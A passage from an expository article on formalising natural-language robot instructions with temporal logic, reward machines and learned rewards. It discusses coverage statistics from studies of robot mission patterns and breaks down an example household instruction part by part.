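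This shows which part of the instruction is uncertain. A user can check that the rule applies at every step and prohibits vacuuming, not waiting, but what counts as busy depends on the VLM.

Even definite questions can be hard for a VLM. The prompt for RM-VLM's robot scene includes a rule that a partly open window does not count as open and a description of where the handle should be, yet the VLM was right about the window only 59% of the time. With "busy", there may also be no agreed answer. Somebody would first have to decide which images show a busy room to supply the correct labels that RM-VLM needs, and those labels would then define the word, much as a limit of 5 newtons defines "gently".

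The same approach can help with counting. RM-VLM prompts the language model not to write propositions that count things, because the reward machine should track progress. Without this rule, "there are as many boxes as balls in the crate" could be a single proposition, which would work as long as the VLM could see and count everything in the crate.

### How much real language fits?

The most detailed figures come from Menghi and colleagues, who catalogued 22 patterns for robot missions, each with a formula. To find the patterns, they searched four leading robotics journals and conferences from 2013 to 2017 for papers whose titles suggested robot movement and which described at least one mission involving movement. This gave them 245 mission descriptions from 306 papers. They dropped keywords that only named an action, such as "balance", because they were interested in how actions and movements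 unfold over time.

They then tested the catalogue on 436 other requirements in English. Of these, 428 came from files for 11 robot applications written in Spectra, a tool for specifying robot behaviour, and eight came from papers on a similar tool, LTLMoP. Two of the researchers independently tried to express each requirement with the patterns:

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one researcher could not express it | 66 |
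| At least one researcher found it ambiguous | 102 |
| The researchers chose different patterns | 156 |
| The researchers chose the same patterns | 112 |

The patterns therefore covered 370 requirements, or 85%. But the researchers independently reached the same translation for only 112 of these, less than a third. In 156 cases they chose different patterns even though neither had found the requirement ambiguous.

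The catalogue also covered 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications (92%), but the researchers expanded it during the test. At first, only 424 of the 1,216 specifications from Spectra matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns. The catalogue covered many of the others after the researchers added variants of their patterns for reactions to events. They also counted 127 statements about a system's starting state, which contain no temporal operators.

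These figures are weak evidence of how people talk to robots at home. The missions came from researchers, and most of the test sentences came from files that already contained a formal specification of the robot's behaviour. The catalogue's patterns probably fit a smaller share of everyday language. An instruction that matches none of the 22 patterns might still have a formula, so the figures may also understate what temporal logic can express.

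Other kinds of missions need other patterns. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) applied existing robotic patterns to requirements from space missions. Many fitted, but the researchers had to add five new patterns and several variants. Translators may also cover only part of the catalogue. Liu and colleagues built Lang2LTL around 15 of the 22 patterns, all for navigation.

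In an early study, Wang and colleagues paid six people who did not know the logic and had no background in robotics or language processing to describe recordings of a robot in their own words. The 1,000 sentences contained 266 different words, while the target logic had only a handful of symbols for objects, places and relations. The researchers doubted that LTL could fully capture all the sentences. Even so, about 80% of the parser's formulas were consistent with all three recordings of the behaviour, and the robot correctly carried out formulas from the best version of the parser in about 43% of environments.

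The 43% mostly reflects the robot's planner. On computer-generated sentences, a parser trained on correct formulas got 91% exactly right, but the robot succeeded in only 37% of environments. The 80% is too generous, because a formula that requires too little is consistent with almost any recording. On the computer-generated sentences, 83% of the formulas from a parser trained without correct formulas were consistent with the recordings, but only 9% were equivalent to the correct formula.

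The sentences also described recordings of a robot rather than giving it instructions. Wang and colleagues left negation out of the logic because people rarely used it spontaneously. But people describing a recording have little reason to mention what the robot didn't do, even though they often want to prohibit something when they give an instruction.

### One household instruction, part by part

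Suppose somebody tells a robot: "Put all the toys away gently, then vacuum the living room, preferably when it isn't busy, and never go into the nursery." Let a mean that all the toys are away, v that the robot is vacuuming the living room, and n that it is in the nursery. The core of the instruction is

F v ∧ (¬v U a) ∧ G ¬n.

This requires the robot to vacuum at some point, but not before the toys are away, and to stay out of the nursery throughout. (If v only marks that the robot has started, the designer needs another proposition for a finished floor.) The rest of the instruction is harder to formalise:

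| Part | With a reward machine | With a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| "then" | Exact | Requires a model that remembers the order of events |
| "never go into the nursery" | Exact as a rule, though the agent may still break it | The model may treat a short visit as a minor fault |
| "all the toys" | Requires a list of toys or a detector for a tidy room | The model can judge an image of the room |
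| "gently" | Requires a limit on force or speed | The model can learn from examples, and the limit can depend on the toy |
| "preferably" | Requires a number for the extra reward | The model has a trade-off that nobody has written down |
| "busy" | Requires a detector with a chosen boundary | The model's judgement affects the whole estimate |

The best argument for the formula is that it specifies exactly what the agent will be rewarded for. Before training, the user can decide whether the robot may vacuum one corner while toys remain in another. After training, the designer can check which clause an episode violated. If the user later allows the robot into the nursery, the designer can delete one clause without changing the rest.

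The best argument for a learned reward is that a definition can be precise and still wrong. A force limit of 5 newtons may be too strict for a wooden train and too loose for a paper aeroplane. A model trained on many examples of careful handling could take the toy into account, and it could accept a new word before anyone defines it. But the model may also reward a quick, rough clean-up, and the user may only find out by watching the robot.

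The formula can specify the order and the ban, a VLM can detect whether the toys are away and whether the room is busy, and a learned model can reward gentle handling within the first step. Someone still has to decide how to weigh gentleness against finishing sooner.

Neither kind of reward can recover a purpose that the speaker left out. If the nursery is off limits because a baby is asleep, the robot shouldn't vacuum right outside the door, although the formula allows it. If it is off limits because of wet paint, the noise doesn't matter. A learned model might guess that a nursery contains a sleeping baby, but the instruction is the same in both cases. To find out the reason, the robot would need to see into the room or ask.
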